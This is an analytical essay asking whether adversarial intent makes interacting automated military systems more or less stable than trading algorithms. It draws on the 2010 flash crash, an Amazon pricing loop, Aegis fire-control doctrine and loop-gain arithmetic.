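# Does adversarial intent make interacting military systems more or less stable than trading algorithms?

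## Flash crashes, flash wars and what stability means

A flash crash is a very fast fall and recovery of market prices, caused mostly by automated orders reacting to one another. The most famous one happened in the United States on 6 May 2010. A flash war would be an exchange of attacks between automated systems that escalates faster than people can stop it. It is still a hypothesis, and much of its plausibility comes from the comparison with markets.

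The comparison between flash crashes and flash wars leaves out adversarial intent. Trading firms compete for money, while opposing armed forces each aim to make the other side worse off, including by deceiving or exploiting its systems. This intent might make military systems more stable than trading algorithms, because their designers expect such attempts, or less stable, because neither side wants to keep the other's systems working well.

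### The crash of 6 May 2010

The standard account of the flash crash is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010), by staff of two American market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Worry about European debt had already made it a bad day for the markets. Standing offers to buy the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m.

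At 2:32 on 6 May, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, through an algorithm. The company had set the algorithm to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and it sold the contracts in 20 minutes. When the company had earlier combined manual orders with algorithms that took price and time into account, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

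High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell rapidly and hold positions only briefly, probably bought the first contracts the algorithm sold. They built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts, then between 2:41 and 2:44 sold about 2,000 into a falling market. Their trading raised the volume, which made the sell algorithm sell faster. Soon the high-frequency traders were mostly passing contracts back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Buy orders for the E-Mini shrank to about $58 million, under 1% of the morning's level, and the price fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

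At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then climbed, even though the sell algorithm kept following the same rule until about 2:51. The pause was enough to stop the fall because it interrupted other traders' reactions.

Trading in individual shares was disrupted more severely. Many firms' trading systems had paused automatically, some firms withdrew from the market altogether, and many trades went through at a penny or less, or at prices as high as $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00. After the close, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities that had been made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

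People still dispute the causes. CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, replied that the big order was an honest hedge and came to 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume. Waddell & Reed, the company behind the order, also defended it, saying in a statement in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* that markets normally absorb trades of that size easily. The share of a whole day's volume is a weak defence for an order that ran for 20 minutes in a thin market, but it does suggest that the order was unlikely to be the sole cause. Pete Kyle, in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, argues that high-frequency traders held too little to cause or prevent the crash. But he also finds that their burst of trading sped up the 9% order and probably increased its effect on the price. The regulators agree with Kyle about this feedback between the order and the traders.

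### An analogy without a documented case

*When 'Killer Robots' Declare War*, an April 2015 essay in Defense One, explicitly moved from markets to weapons. In its example of cyber conflict, Country A breaks into Country B's networks to steal information. B's defences trace the intrusion and automatically attack A's computers, A's defences respond in kind, and the cycle repeats. As the attacks multiply, they cross preset limits that trigger retaliation against new networks. Officials who step in early face a dilemma, because whichever side stops first is left vulnerable to the other. The essay acknowledged that automatic counterattack was not American policy and would be very hard to carry out.

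Nobody has publicly documented a flash war, and later writers still treat it as hypothetical. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) presents automated missile retaliation as something "we can imagine", and the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law writes that a flash war "could erupt". The reported uses of AI in recent fighting look different. CNA's *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military ‘kill chains’*, a commentary on the 2026 war, describes tools that sift intelligence so that commanders can choose and strike targets sooner. This use has its own dangers, but it speeds up human decisions and doesn't involve opposing automated systems reacting to each other.

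It is unclear how reassuring the lack of recorded flash wars should be. As recently as 2016, Paul Scharre wrote in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist". Opposing automated systems have had few chances to trigger one another, and a government that came close to such an accident would have reasons to keep it secret.

### Loop gain

Hammond and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), describe a feedback loop as a cycle in which a system's output becomes part of its input, amplifying or dampening what the system does. They trace financial crashes and some military conflicts to such loops, and say that speed distinguishes the flash crash.

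Loop gain is the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks after each of two systems has reacted once to the other. If it is above 1, the disturbance grows with every round. The pair is stable, in this sense, when its loop gain is below 1, because the disturbance then dies out.

Two booksellers on Amazon provided an unusually clear example in 2011. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, by the biologist Michael Eisen (2011), describes how a genetics textbook, *The Making of a Fly*, reached that price. According to Eisen's reconstruction, quoted in Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon*, a seller called profnath set its price once a day at 0.9983 times that of a rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

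Each rule was reasonable on its own. Profnath seems to have had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than any other seller, as Eisen explains in a passage reprinted in *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies* (Hern, 2012). The higher-priced seller probably had no copy. Eisen guesses, in an account AskWoody retells, that it counted on its sales ranking to attract a buyer, and that the extra 27% would cover the cost of buying profnath's copy and reselling it.

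One full round multiplies the price by both numbers:

$$G = 0.9983 \times 1.270589 \approx 1.268$$

The price therefore rises by about 27% a round and doubles roughly every three days. With an illustrative starting price of $100, the price after $n$ rounds is $100 \times G^n$, which passes $23 million at the 52nd round, a little over seven weeks in.

If bordeebook had matched its rival's price, with a multiplier of 1.0, the loop gain would have been 0.9983 and the price would have drifted down. A $100 book would have fallen to about $91.50 after 52 rounds and taken some 400 rounds to halve in price. The tipping point is a multiplier of 1/0.9983, or about 1.0017, so any markup above roughly a sixth of one per cent would eventually have sent the price up.

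Profnath's rule was a damping rule, since it cut the price a little each time, but it made almost no difference because the loop depends on the product of the two multipliers. To keep that product below 1 against a rival that multiplied by 1.27, profnath would have had to undercut by more than 21% every day. The same arithmetic applies to two armed forces, at least as a first approximation, so restraint on one side steadies the pair only if it is strong enough to offset what the other side does.

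The gain varies in most real loops, as the E-Mini illustrates. The sell algorithm sold contracts equal to 9% of the market's volume. If one ignores all other trading, its sales would keep growing only if each contract it sold set off more than about eleven contracts of trading (1 divided by 0.09). This rough calculation suggests how a rule could be harmless in an ordinary market but dangerous once high-frequency traders were turning over thousands of contracts to add a couple of hundred to their holdings. The preset limits in the Defense One scenario would work similarly. A small intrusion might fade out, but a larger one could cross a limit, widen the retaliation and push the gain above 1.

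### How a runaway starts, how far it goes and what it costs

People who call a system unstable may have any of three questions in mind: how easily a runaway starts, how far it runs before something stops it, and how much harm it does. Loop gain mostly answers the question of starting. How far the runaway goes depends also on how long each round takes and how long it is before anyone or anything intervenes. If a round takes time $t$ and the stop comes at time $T$, the disturbance has grown by a factor of

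$$G^{T/t}$$

In the booksellers' case, a round took a day. If the two programs had checked prices every 12 hours, the price would have risen from $100 to about $5.5 trillion in the same 52 days. At one round a second, it would have reached $23 million in less than a minute. The loop ran until somebody saw the price. According to UPI (2011), Eisen thought an Amazon worker had probably corrected it by hand. The new prices were $106.23 and $134.97. The second was still 1.27 times the first, so at least one of the two rules was apparently still in use.

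Scharre divides the risk of autonomous weapons in a similar way. He separates the probability that a system stops doing what its operators intend, the time before they can correct it, and the inherent hazard of its task, which is far greater for a driverless car than for a toaster. The kind of human control mainly affects the time before correction. A semi-autonomous system stops after each task and waits for approval, a supervised one carries on unless a person intervenes, and with a fully autonomous one nobody can intervene in time. In the formula, waiting for approval makes $t$ long because every round proceeds at human speed. Under supervision the rounds stay fast and a person has to keep $T$ short, which is hard if a round takes milliseconds.

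Runaway military systems can clearly do more harm than runaway trading algorithms. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) points out that the stock market recovered from its losses of 2010, whereas nobody could fully repair the destruction from even one nuclear weapon. Nor can anyone reverse a missile strike the way an exchange can cancel 20,000 trades after the close. A rare and brief runaway among weapons could easily be worse than a long one among booksellers' algorithms. But this would be true whatever effect hostility has on the machines' behaviour, so comparing their stability means comparing how easily runaways start and how far they go.

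### What adversarial intent consists of

Adversarial intent has three parts, which need not push in the same direction.

Part of adversarial intent is having opposed payoffs, so that what is good for one side is bad for the other. Markets already have plenty of this. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law calls trading algorithms inherently adversarial because they try to exploit market inefficiencies while avoiding losses, and it adds that the 2010 crash happened in a tightly regulated market. But a trader who profits from a rival's mistake usually gains nothing more if the rival is ruined, while an armed force may count the enemy's loss as a gain in itself.

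Deliberate exploitation goes further, because one side studies the other's system to make it misbehave. Scharre lists hacking and enemy manipulation of a weapon's behaviour among the possible causes of "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons turn on their own forces. *Out of the Loop Again* raises the possibility that a third party hacks an automated nuclear system to start a war between two of its enemies. An exploiter could trigger a runaway at will, but runaways can also happen without exploitation. In the booksellers' loop, both programs did what their owners had set them to do, and the price still ran away.

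Military rivals also refuse to share information about their systems. The booksellers did not publish their pricing rules, but their prices were public, and an outsider could infer the rules by watching for a few days. After the 2010 crash, trading firms gave interviews to regulators, who published what they learned. An armed force hides its rules and, where it can, its moves, so a rival has to guess how its systems will respond and may not get good evidence until a crisis.

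Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, distinguishes contests by how far the sides' payoffs are opposed. In a zero-sum game, whatever one side gains the other loses. No outcome is bad for both, so the sides have nothing to gain from joint restraint. In a mixed-motive game, the sides compete but both want to avoid some outcomes, so each has something to gain from joint restraint even while it tries to get the better of the other. The cyber exchange in the Defense One essay is a mixed-motive game because both countries would rather end it, though each is afraid to stop first.

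### The two rival claims

One argument is that adversarial intent makes military systems more stable than trading algorithms, because designers who expect an enemy build in caution, secrecy and conservative defaults that markets lack. Such defaults make a system hold fire, slow down or hand control to a person when it is unsure. An engineer who expected an opponent to study and bait the system would be unlikely to have approved a selling program that ignored the price.

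The opposing claim is that enmity removes sources of stability that markets rely on. Exchanges have an interest in stability, as do liquidity providers, the traders who stand ready to buy and sell and who earn the difference between the two prices. An exchange can also act on that interest with circuit breakers, which pause trading for everyone on it when prices move too far too fast. No comparable authority can pause two hostile armed forces at once, and each may see the other's pause as a chance to gain an advantage.

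These claims are partly compatible. Caution, if it is real, lowers the loop gain or lengthens each round, while the loss of a common interest in stopping delays any intervention. Military runaways could therefore be harder to start than market ones and also harder to stop. Secrecy is more difficult to reconcile. The first claim counts it as a protection, because an enemy cannot easily exploit a rule it does not know, but secrecy also means that neither side can tell whether the two rules multiplied together give a loop gain above 1.

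## The case that enemies build more cautious machines

The argument that hostility makes machines steadier starts with the caution of the people who own and design them. A weapon that escapes control is often closer to its owner's forces than to the enemy's, so its owner is likely to suffer first. Engineers who expect deception build in checks on sensor data. Crews hold weapons back until someone authorizes their release, and secrecy leaves an opponent with less to exploit. Parts of the argument come from political scientists, a naval officer and a research manager. Paul Scharre supplies much of the evidence, but he takes the danger of a flash war seriously.

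### Why an armed force fears its own weapons

Even a commander who cares only about winning has reason to want reliable machines. Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, in *Policy Roundtable*, a set of essays on AI and international security, write that safety is another way of saying effectiveness, and that "militaries more than anyone want their weapons systems to work". They call much of AI brittle, meaning it performs well on the task it was trained for but can fail badly outside it. Brittle systems cause accidents and are easy to deceive.

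An owner can also lose the weapon altogether. In 2011, American operators lost their link to an RQ-170 stealth drone over western Afghanistan, and within days Iranian television was showing the aircraft almost undamaged. In *Army of None*, his book on autonomous weapons, Scharre recounts reports that Iran had jammed the link and fed the drone false GPS signals. American sources denied this.

Fear of self-harm can't be the whole explanation, though, because trading firms have it too. Knight Capital handled 17% of all trades on the New York Stock Exchange and NASDAQ when it switched on a new automated system one morning in the summer of 2012. The program split large orders into small ones but, according to Scharre, failed to register that the small ones had gone through, so it sent them again, at more than a thousand trades a second. The program had no kill switch, and engineers needed 45 minutes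 to stop it. By then it had made 4 million trades. Scharre puts the firm's net loss at $460 million, more than its $365 million in assets.

Knight suffered most of the damage itself. The firm had good reason to fear a runaway program, yet it had no adequate way to stop one. So if military systems are more cautious, something besides their owners' self-interest must be the cause.

### Expecting to be deceived

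One reason enemies might build more cautious machines is that they expect to be deceived. Trading programs commonly treat public prices and volumes as facts. The sell algorithm of 6 May 2010 set its pace by the previous minute's volume, without checking whether that volume came from buyers who meant to hold the contracts or from fast traders passing them around.

People have exploited this kind of trust. Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader, pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and spoofing, which is placing orders with the intent to cancel them in order to create a false impression of demand. His program did this in the E-Mini market on the day of the flash crash. Scharre thinks blaming Sarao for the crash is too simple, partly because the program was reportedly off during the steepest fall.

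Weapons designers assume that somebody will try to fool their systems. Horowitz and colleagues describe an experiment at MIT in which researchers altered a model turtle so that an image-recognition program reliably took it for a rifle. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, set up a programme called GARD to build systems that resist such tricks. A related programme, TrojAI, tries to detect enemy tampering with the data used to train an algorithm. But in 2019 Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green wrote in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that there was no known solution to the weakness that the turtle experiment exploited.

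Suspicion affects stability by lowering the loop gain. Suppose that an attack consists of many small intrusions, and that each of two systems answers every intrusion with 1.2 of its own. The loop gain is

$$1.2 \times 1.2 = 1.44$$

and the exchange doubles about every two rounds. Now suppose that both designers require confirmation from a second sensor before any reply, and that 70% of intrusions pass the check. Each multiplier falls to 0.84 and the loop gain becomes

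$$0.84 \times 0.84 \approx 0.71$$

so the exchange dies out. If only one side adds the check, the gain is 0.84 × 1.2, or 1.008. The exchange then still grows, but it takes 87 rounds to double. The numbers are invented, and real intrusions would not be so uniform. But a modest amount of doubt on both sides can be enough to stop a runaway, and doubt on one side alone can buy a great deal of time.

The more drastic response to an unpredictable enemy is not to automate. Jon Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* revives the objections of David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from an advisory panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's planned automated missile defence. Parnas argued that fire-control software has to rest on assumptions about the enemy's weapons, and that the enemy can invalidate some of those assumptions on the day of battle. Engineers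 also could not test the system under realistic conditions. Programmers had made other military software reliable by repairing it in the field, but a missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for that.

Lindsay argues more generally that the usefulness of machine learning depends on institutions. Machine learning makes prediction easy, but using a prediction also takes good data and human judgment about which outcomes matter. Both depend on institutions such as shared technical standards, enforceable agreements and settled expectations of how others will behave. Commerce has these, and exchanges have them to an unusual degree, including a common format for orders and rules for settling disputes. War is rare, so there is little data, and the people fighting it disagree about its aims even within one army. Lindsay also notes that machine learning works best when its subject changes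 slowly, so AI that sped up war would undermine one of the conditions it needs to work well.

If Lindsay is right, armed forces will get dependable automation mainly for stable, well-defined problems. A long exchange between two automated forces is then unlikely, because neither side could leave the fighting to its machines. Markets are much better suited to long automated exchanges. But this doesn't establish that anyone will show restraint, since a government may field a system before finding out that it doesn't work. Lindsay does not claim that enmity makes machines safe, and expects military AI to bring unmanageable complexity and more suffering in long, limited conflicts. More general AI would also weaken the argument about scarce data, though probably not the one about judgment.

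### Weapons held unless released

The best evidence for the case is Aegis, the computer system that controls the radar and weapons on more than 80 American warships. Scharre watched a demonstration at the Navy's training centre in Virginia, led by its commander, Captain Pete Galluch.

Aegis has four settings for engaging a target. In Manual, a person directs each engagement. In Semi-Auto, the computer works out part of the aiming solution and a person decides whether to fire. Auto SM automates more of the work, but a person must still act before anything launches. Auto-Special is the only setting in which the system fires by itself at whatever meets its criteria, while the crew watches and can intervene. A ship can combine settings, such as Auto SM against aircraft and Auto-Special against cruise missiles, which give less warning.

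The ship's officers begin writing these rules, which the Navy calls doctrine, months before a deployment. Only the captain may activate them or delegate that power, in writing, to the tactical action officer on watch. Galluch said he was comfortable sailing for months with no doctrine active, as long as the doctrine was tested and ready.

A hardware lock called the Fire Inhibit Switch underlies all four settings. No voltage reaches the weapons unless someone inserts a key and turns it until the light goes from red to green. While the light is red, the crew can test its rules at sea without risking a launch, and see whether anything in the area would set one off in peacetime.

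In the simulator, a manual shot took well under a minute, and Semi-Auto cut that by more than half. In Auto-Special, the missiles launched within a few seconds. Even in that mode, the key stayed on red until Galluch ordered it turned to green, and the officer turned it back after the launch. In a final run, the crew destroyed a simulated missile in flight. The four settings therefore affect how long each round takes, but a person can still end the exchange quickly by turning the key.

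Trading firms similarly test a program before release by running it on real market data with trading switched off. Scharre compares this to testing Aegis with the key on red. But in live operation, Knight's engineers had no key to turn back. It is harder to say how much of this difference is due to having an enemy. The Navy refined its procedures partly because an Aegis ship had shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, so its caution may come as much from that accident as from any opponent.

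American policy includes some of the same caution. In 2012, a group led by Scharre produced Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, which the department reissued in 2023. The directive requires developers to reduce both the probability and the consequences of failures, and to test systems realistically enough to show that they will work against adversaries who change their behaviour to defeat them. A weapon must complete its engagement within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must default to caution by ending the engagement or getting further input from an operator. The mutual fund's algorithm in 2010 had no comparable limit on time or price.

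The 2023 version of the directive may still be in force. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. The deadline passed in September, and the Pentagon does not seem to have published a new text. The directive's reach depends partly on what counts as an autonomous weapon, and no one can agree on that, according to Tan (2026) in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

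The Pentagon's written policy may not reach the people building its systems. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal departments for Congress, reported on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says officials on four of them reported that their requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. These principles come from a 2021 memo, not from Directive 3000.09, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Still, the findings cast some doubt on the claim that the Pentagon fears its own weapons enough to build them cautiously.

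Attackers sometimes build in restraint. Stuxnet, a computer worm that came to light in 2010 and probably targeted Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, did nothing on machines that lacked the industrial controller it targeted. Each copy could spread by USB drive to only three other machines, and the worm was set to erase itself on 24 June 2012. Scharre reports that it nevertheless infected over 100,000 computers. The cap allowed for this growth because each new copy could make three more, which is enough to pass 100,000 in eleven steps. The controller check limited the harm from this spread, and the expiry date limited how long it could last.

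Nuclear weapons must always be ready to launch on a valid order, because deterrence depends on it, but must never detonate by accident or without authority. Political scientists call this the always/never dilemma. Scott Sagan, whose study of American nuclear safety Scharre relies on, judged it effectively impossible to satisfy both demands. The "never" demand is good evidence that enemies build more cautious machines, since trading has nothing like it. An exchange can cancel a bad trade, and a market maker who is unsure can usually stop quoting prices.

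### What an opponent cannot see

An enemy watching an Aegis ship learns much less than a spoofer in a public market, who can watch how other programs respond to each order and adjust. The ship's programmed rules vary with the region and the mission, so lessons from a ship in the Persian Gulf may not apply to one in the western Pacific. If the captain keeps the rules switched off in peacetime, an intruder who tests the ship's reactions sees only how the crew behaves. The Navy would not let Scharre record the exact commands the sailors used.

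The Pentagon is also secretive about its broader rules. It revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing the change, and the only edition now public dates from 2018, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. All this makes deliberate exploitation harder, but writers disagree about whether it also slows unintended escalation.

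### Time to think

Weapons also have to cross physical space. Bradford Tousley, who directed an office at DARPA, told Scharre that automated trading was a "great analogy" for military automation, but he was not concerned about a flash war. Even a hypersonic munition, he said, might take 20 minutes to travel 700 miles. (At five times the speed of sound, the usual threshold for "hypersonic", it would take about 12 minutes, which is still slow compared with automated trading.) If each side's reply took 20 minutes to land, a full round would last 40 minutes. An exchange of 52 rounds, the number that carried the booksellers' price past $23 million, would then take almost 35 hours, long enough for somebody to notice.

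This protection depends on each side waiting for the other's weapons to arrive. If a system replies as soon as it detects a launch, each round lasts only as long as it takes to detect and launch, and missiles from several rounds may be in the air at once. Weapons fired between ships or drones in narrow waters may also arrive within seconds. Tousley made an exception for electronic warfare and cyberspace, where he thought a bad event could happen in milliseconds. His objection is therefore strong against a runaway exchange of long-range missiles, but it doesn't rule out the cyber exchange in the Defense One essay.

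Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green argue that automation, used properly, could give leaders more time to decide in nuclear operations by processing information and passing on orders faster. Suppose a warning gives a government 15 minutes and its staff need five of them to assess the data. If software does the assessment in one minute, the leaders gain four. They also warn that badly designed automation can make a warning system opaque and tempt people to surrender their judgment to it. The benefit also depends on leaders using the extra minutes to think. If they reply sooner instead, each round becomes shorter and the software has made things worse.

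Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green also thought risk-averse government bureaucracies were unlikely to be among the first to adopt machine learning, particularly for high-risk tasks such as nuclear operations. That was reasonable in 2019 and still seems plausible for nuclear launch decisions, but much less so for the Pentagon as a whole.

### What the case assumes

The case assumes that an armed force can be cautious without serious risk. But confirmation takes time, and a ship may be hit while waiting for it. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green expect governments to accept riskier forms of autonomy if they fear losing their ability to retaliate after a nuclear strike. A more threatening enemy gives such a government a reason to be less careful. Horowitz and colleagues also warn that countries that believe they are in a race may put speed first and field less reliable systems.

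The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine follows this reasoning. It states that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", as NDTV reports, though a Pentagon official said a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. A September 2026 memo on drone defences tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using the defences, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo leaves the rules for operating these defences unchanged, but it counts delay as a risk, and conservative defaults work largely by making systems wait.

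The case also assumes that a system that is cautious about firing first will be cautious about firing back. A system can have the first kind of caution without the second, and the loop gain depends on the second. Aegis crews normally keep their automatic rules switched off, but they also prepare a set of rules for "saturation", when more threats arrive than ten or twelve people can handle, and one button activates the whole set. This is sensible for a ship defending itself and may even calm the exchange, because shooting down a missile reduces the attack without hitting the attacker. If designers applied the same logic to a system that struck back at the enemy's launchers, it would rarely start an exchange but could easily keep one going, because its loop gain would be below 1 for small incidents and above 1 for large ones.

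Nuclear deterrence has this asymmetry by design, since the "always" half of the rule is a promise to retaliate. Governments also promise in advance to respond to much smaller acts. In 2013, after a Chinese drone flew over islands that both countries claim, Japan announced that it would shoot down any drone entering its territory, a more aggressive rule than the one it applied to crewed aircraft. According to Scharre, China answered that it would consider an attack on its drones an act of war and would strike back.

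## The case that enmity removes what steadies a market

The main argument that enmity makes automated systems less stable is that no one can halt both sides at once, the way an exchange can halt its traders. Supporters also argue that an enemy will try to make a system fail, and that two hostile systems are difficult to test together.

### An enemy working against the system

In his 2016 report on operational risk, Scharre begins with what the sociologist Charles Perrow called normal accidents, failures that are bound to happen eventually in a complex system whose parts depend closely on one another. Nuclear power plants and spacecraft have them even though everyone involved wants the system to run safely. A military system also has an enemy who wants it to fail, and Scharre calls this extra danger "adversarial risk".

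Scharre lists six ways failures can arise in such a setting. An enemy can hack the system, spoof it with false data, or exploit its predictable behaviour without breaking into it, which he calls behavioural hacking. For example, an enemy who knew what a ship's defences would fire at could send cheap decoys until the ship ran out of missiles. Failures can also come from incomplete information, a faster pace, and interactions between the two sides' systems that neither side expected.

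Incomplete information produces false alarms, any of which could start an exchange. A faster pace shortens each round, and unexpected interactions mean that neither side knows how much each response amplifies the last. Deliberate exploitation may be the most serious, because an opponent can search for the particular conditions under which a system overreacts, which chance disturbances rarely produce. But most enemies would rather make a system waste its ammunition or fire on its own side than provoke it into attacking them.

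Trading algorithms face nearly all of this too. Scharre uses the flash crash to illustrate adversarial risk, and he acknowledges that competing traders are unlikely to share their algorithms. He also suggests that behavioural hacking, such as Sarao's alleged manipulation, may have contributed to the crash. One legal difference is that spoofing a market is a crime, while most ruses in war are legal. Still, the six routes describe fierce competition in general and don't show that war is a different kind of contest.

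Scharre stresses that stock markets have outside regulators who can enforce a pause, while in war "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'". He made the same point in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018) and on the 80,000 Hours podcast, where he said that a speed limit on warfare was appealing but he did not know how anyone would impose one.

Arbiters don't keep runaways from starting, though. Scharre reports that a handful of circuit breakers trip on an average trading day, and that more than 1,000 tripped on one day in August 2015. Markets still have small crashes all the time, but the exchanges cut them short. The missing arbiter is therefore a reason to expect military runaways to go further, but it is weaker evidence that they would start more easily.

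### Opponents who cannot rehearse together

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, also describe how fighting could start by mistake. They imagine a severe crisis in which each side has a swarm of armed drones close to the other's. The software has a fraction of a second to respond to any sign of attack, either by evading or by striking back before the enemy destroys the swarm. It might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, or react to a sudden movement or a malfunction. Altmann and Sauer argue that the two sides could not test this interaction beforehand or work out all its possible results.

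The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* makes the stronger claim that nobody could ever train for, test or truly foresee such a sequence of events. This slightly overstates the problem, because an armed force can simulate the enemy's systems and may obtain some of them. But the simulation is only as good as its designers' guesses about the enemy's software, and an update could make the enemy's other drones behave differently from a captured one.

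Trading firms can't rehearse with their rivals either. Tests with trading switched off show a firm how its program would respond to other traders, but not how those traders would respond to the program. However, firms get constant practice in the live market. Altmann and Sauer note that small crashes and interventions happen daily, and each gives firms and exchanges a chance to correct a bad rule before it does much harm.

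Armed forces also get some practice when their ships and aircraft shadow one another. This practice may not teach them much about automated systems if, like the Aegis crews, they keep their automatic rules switched off in peacetime. Keeping the rules off makes an accident less likely on any given day, but two sides' automatic rules might then interact for the first time in a crisis.

Altmann and Sauer limit their argument to opponents who both have such weapons. If only one side has them, no second machine completes the loop at machine speed.

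### Permission to fire back

Governments usually allow their forces to defend themselves, and automated systems are most likely to become linked through this permission. On 80,000 Hours, Scharre said a commander can tell soldiers that they may use force in self-defence but must not start a war. The soldiers may not know exactly what that means, but they can use their judgment. He was less confident that an AI system would understand the consequences as soldiers would.

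Connecting weapons in a network makes the problem harder. Heather Roff, who studies autonomous weapons, argues in the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that one unconnected weapon with limited ammunition has less chance to do serious harm than many weapons connected in a network. She asks whether the simulations used to test weapons would account for interactions within the network.

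A small calculation shows what linking can do to permission to fire back. Suppose that each drone has a 20% chance of answering a shot at itself with one shot of its own. If both sides follow this rule, the loop gain is

$$0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$$

and almost any exchange dies out at once. Now suppose that each side links its drones in groups of six, and that every drone in a group treats a shot at any member as a shot at itself. One shot now draws 6 × 0.2, or 1.2, replies on average. The loop gain becomes

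$$1.2 \times 1.2 = 1.44$$

and the exchange grows, though no individual drone has become any quicker to fire. The figures are invented, and they assume that the drones in a group decide independently. A better network could choose one drone to reply for all six, which would bring the gain back down to 0.04. Linking is dangerous mainly when permissions spread through a network and nobody coordinates the replies.

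What a system may do in self-defence also matters. In 2014 Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor, told Wired about a National Security Agency program called Monstermind. He said it would detect the start of a foreign cyberattack, block it and retaliate automatically. He feared that an attacker could fake the attack's origin and so direct the retaliation at an innocent country.

Duck of Minerva's *Monstermind or the Doomsday Machine?* (2014) accepts Snowden's description and adds that the reply might provoke a further response, automatic or not. A programmer would also have to set the size of the reply in advance, for a situation nobody had seen. The essay argues that if the program can already block the attack, there is no good reason to strike back without a person's approval.

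This last objection is especially strong because a system that only blocks attacks sends nothing back, so its multiplier is zero. That makes the loop gain zero, whatever rule the other side follows. Two purely blocking systems could face each other indefinitely without a runaway. But blocking is not always possible, and a government whose defences let some attacks through will be tempted to strike the source.

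### How markets stop a runaway

American markets use several safeguards. The broadest is a halt to all share trading, which the New York Stock Exchange introduced after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. Neither halt applies in the last 35 minutes of the trading day. A 20% fall at any time ends trading for the day.

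On 6 May 2010, the lowest threshold for a market-wide halt was a 10% fall, which the market as a whole never reached. Regulators later lowered the thresholds, and 7% falls halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. On 16 March the index still closed about 12% down. Investors had real reasons to sell, and those reasons remained even if a pause gave them time to think.

Since 2013, exchanges have also kept each share's price within a band around its average over the previous five minutes, usually 5% either way for large companies and 10% for others. No trade can take place outside the band, a rule that would have prevented the penny trades of 2010. If the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. But during the many pauses of August 2015, some investment funds became hard to price because the shares they held were not trading.

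Brokers must use software that rejects an order before it reaches an exchange if the order is too large, is priced far from the market or would take a customer over a credit limit. This rule came into force in 2011, a year before Knight Capital's trading program went out of control, and regulators fined the firm $12 million for breaking it.

A clearing house makes it less likely that one firm's failure will bring down others. It becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, and it takes deposits from both. As prices move, it demands more money from whoever is losing. If a firm can't pay, the clearing house uses the firm's deposits, and then a common fund, to cover what the firm owes. Traders therefore have less reason to pull out of the market when they hear that a rival is in trouble. But demands for larger deposits can force firms to sell in a falling market, which pushes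 the price down further.

Finally, exchanges can cancel trades made at absurd prices. In 2010 they picked the 60% cut-off after the crash, but they have since published limits in advance, so a trader who buys during a crash can better predict which purchases will stand.

| Safeguard | Effect on a runaway | Could one side adopt it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt | Stops all reactions together | No, it needs a common authority |
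| Price bands | Limit each fall and pause one share | No, they need a common authority |
| Pre-trade checks | Reduce what one firm adds to the loop | Yes |
| Clearing house | Keeps one failure from causing others | No, it needs a common institution |
| Cancelled trades | Reverse some of the harm afterwards | No, they need a common authority |

Some armed forces have adopted their own version of pre-trade checks. The Fire Inhibit Switch on an Aegis ship is arguably stricter than anything a broker must have. The other safeguards have no close military equivalent. Alliances even work somewhat like a clearing house in reverse, since they can turn an attack on one member into a war with all of them.

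### Why pausing alone is not enough

A firm can also pause its own trading, but when many firms did so on 6 May 2010, other traders had almost nobody to buy from or sell to. The five-second pause in E-Mini trading worked because it applied to everyone.

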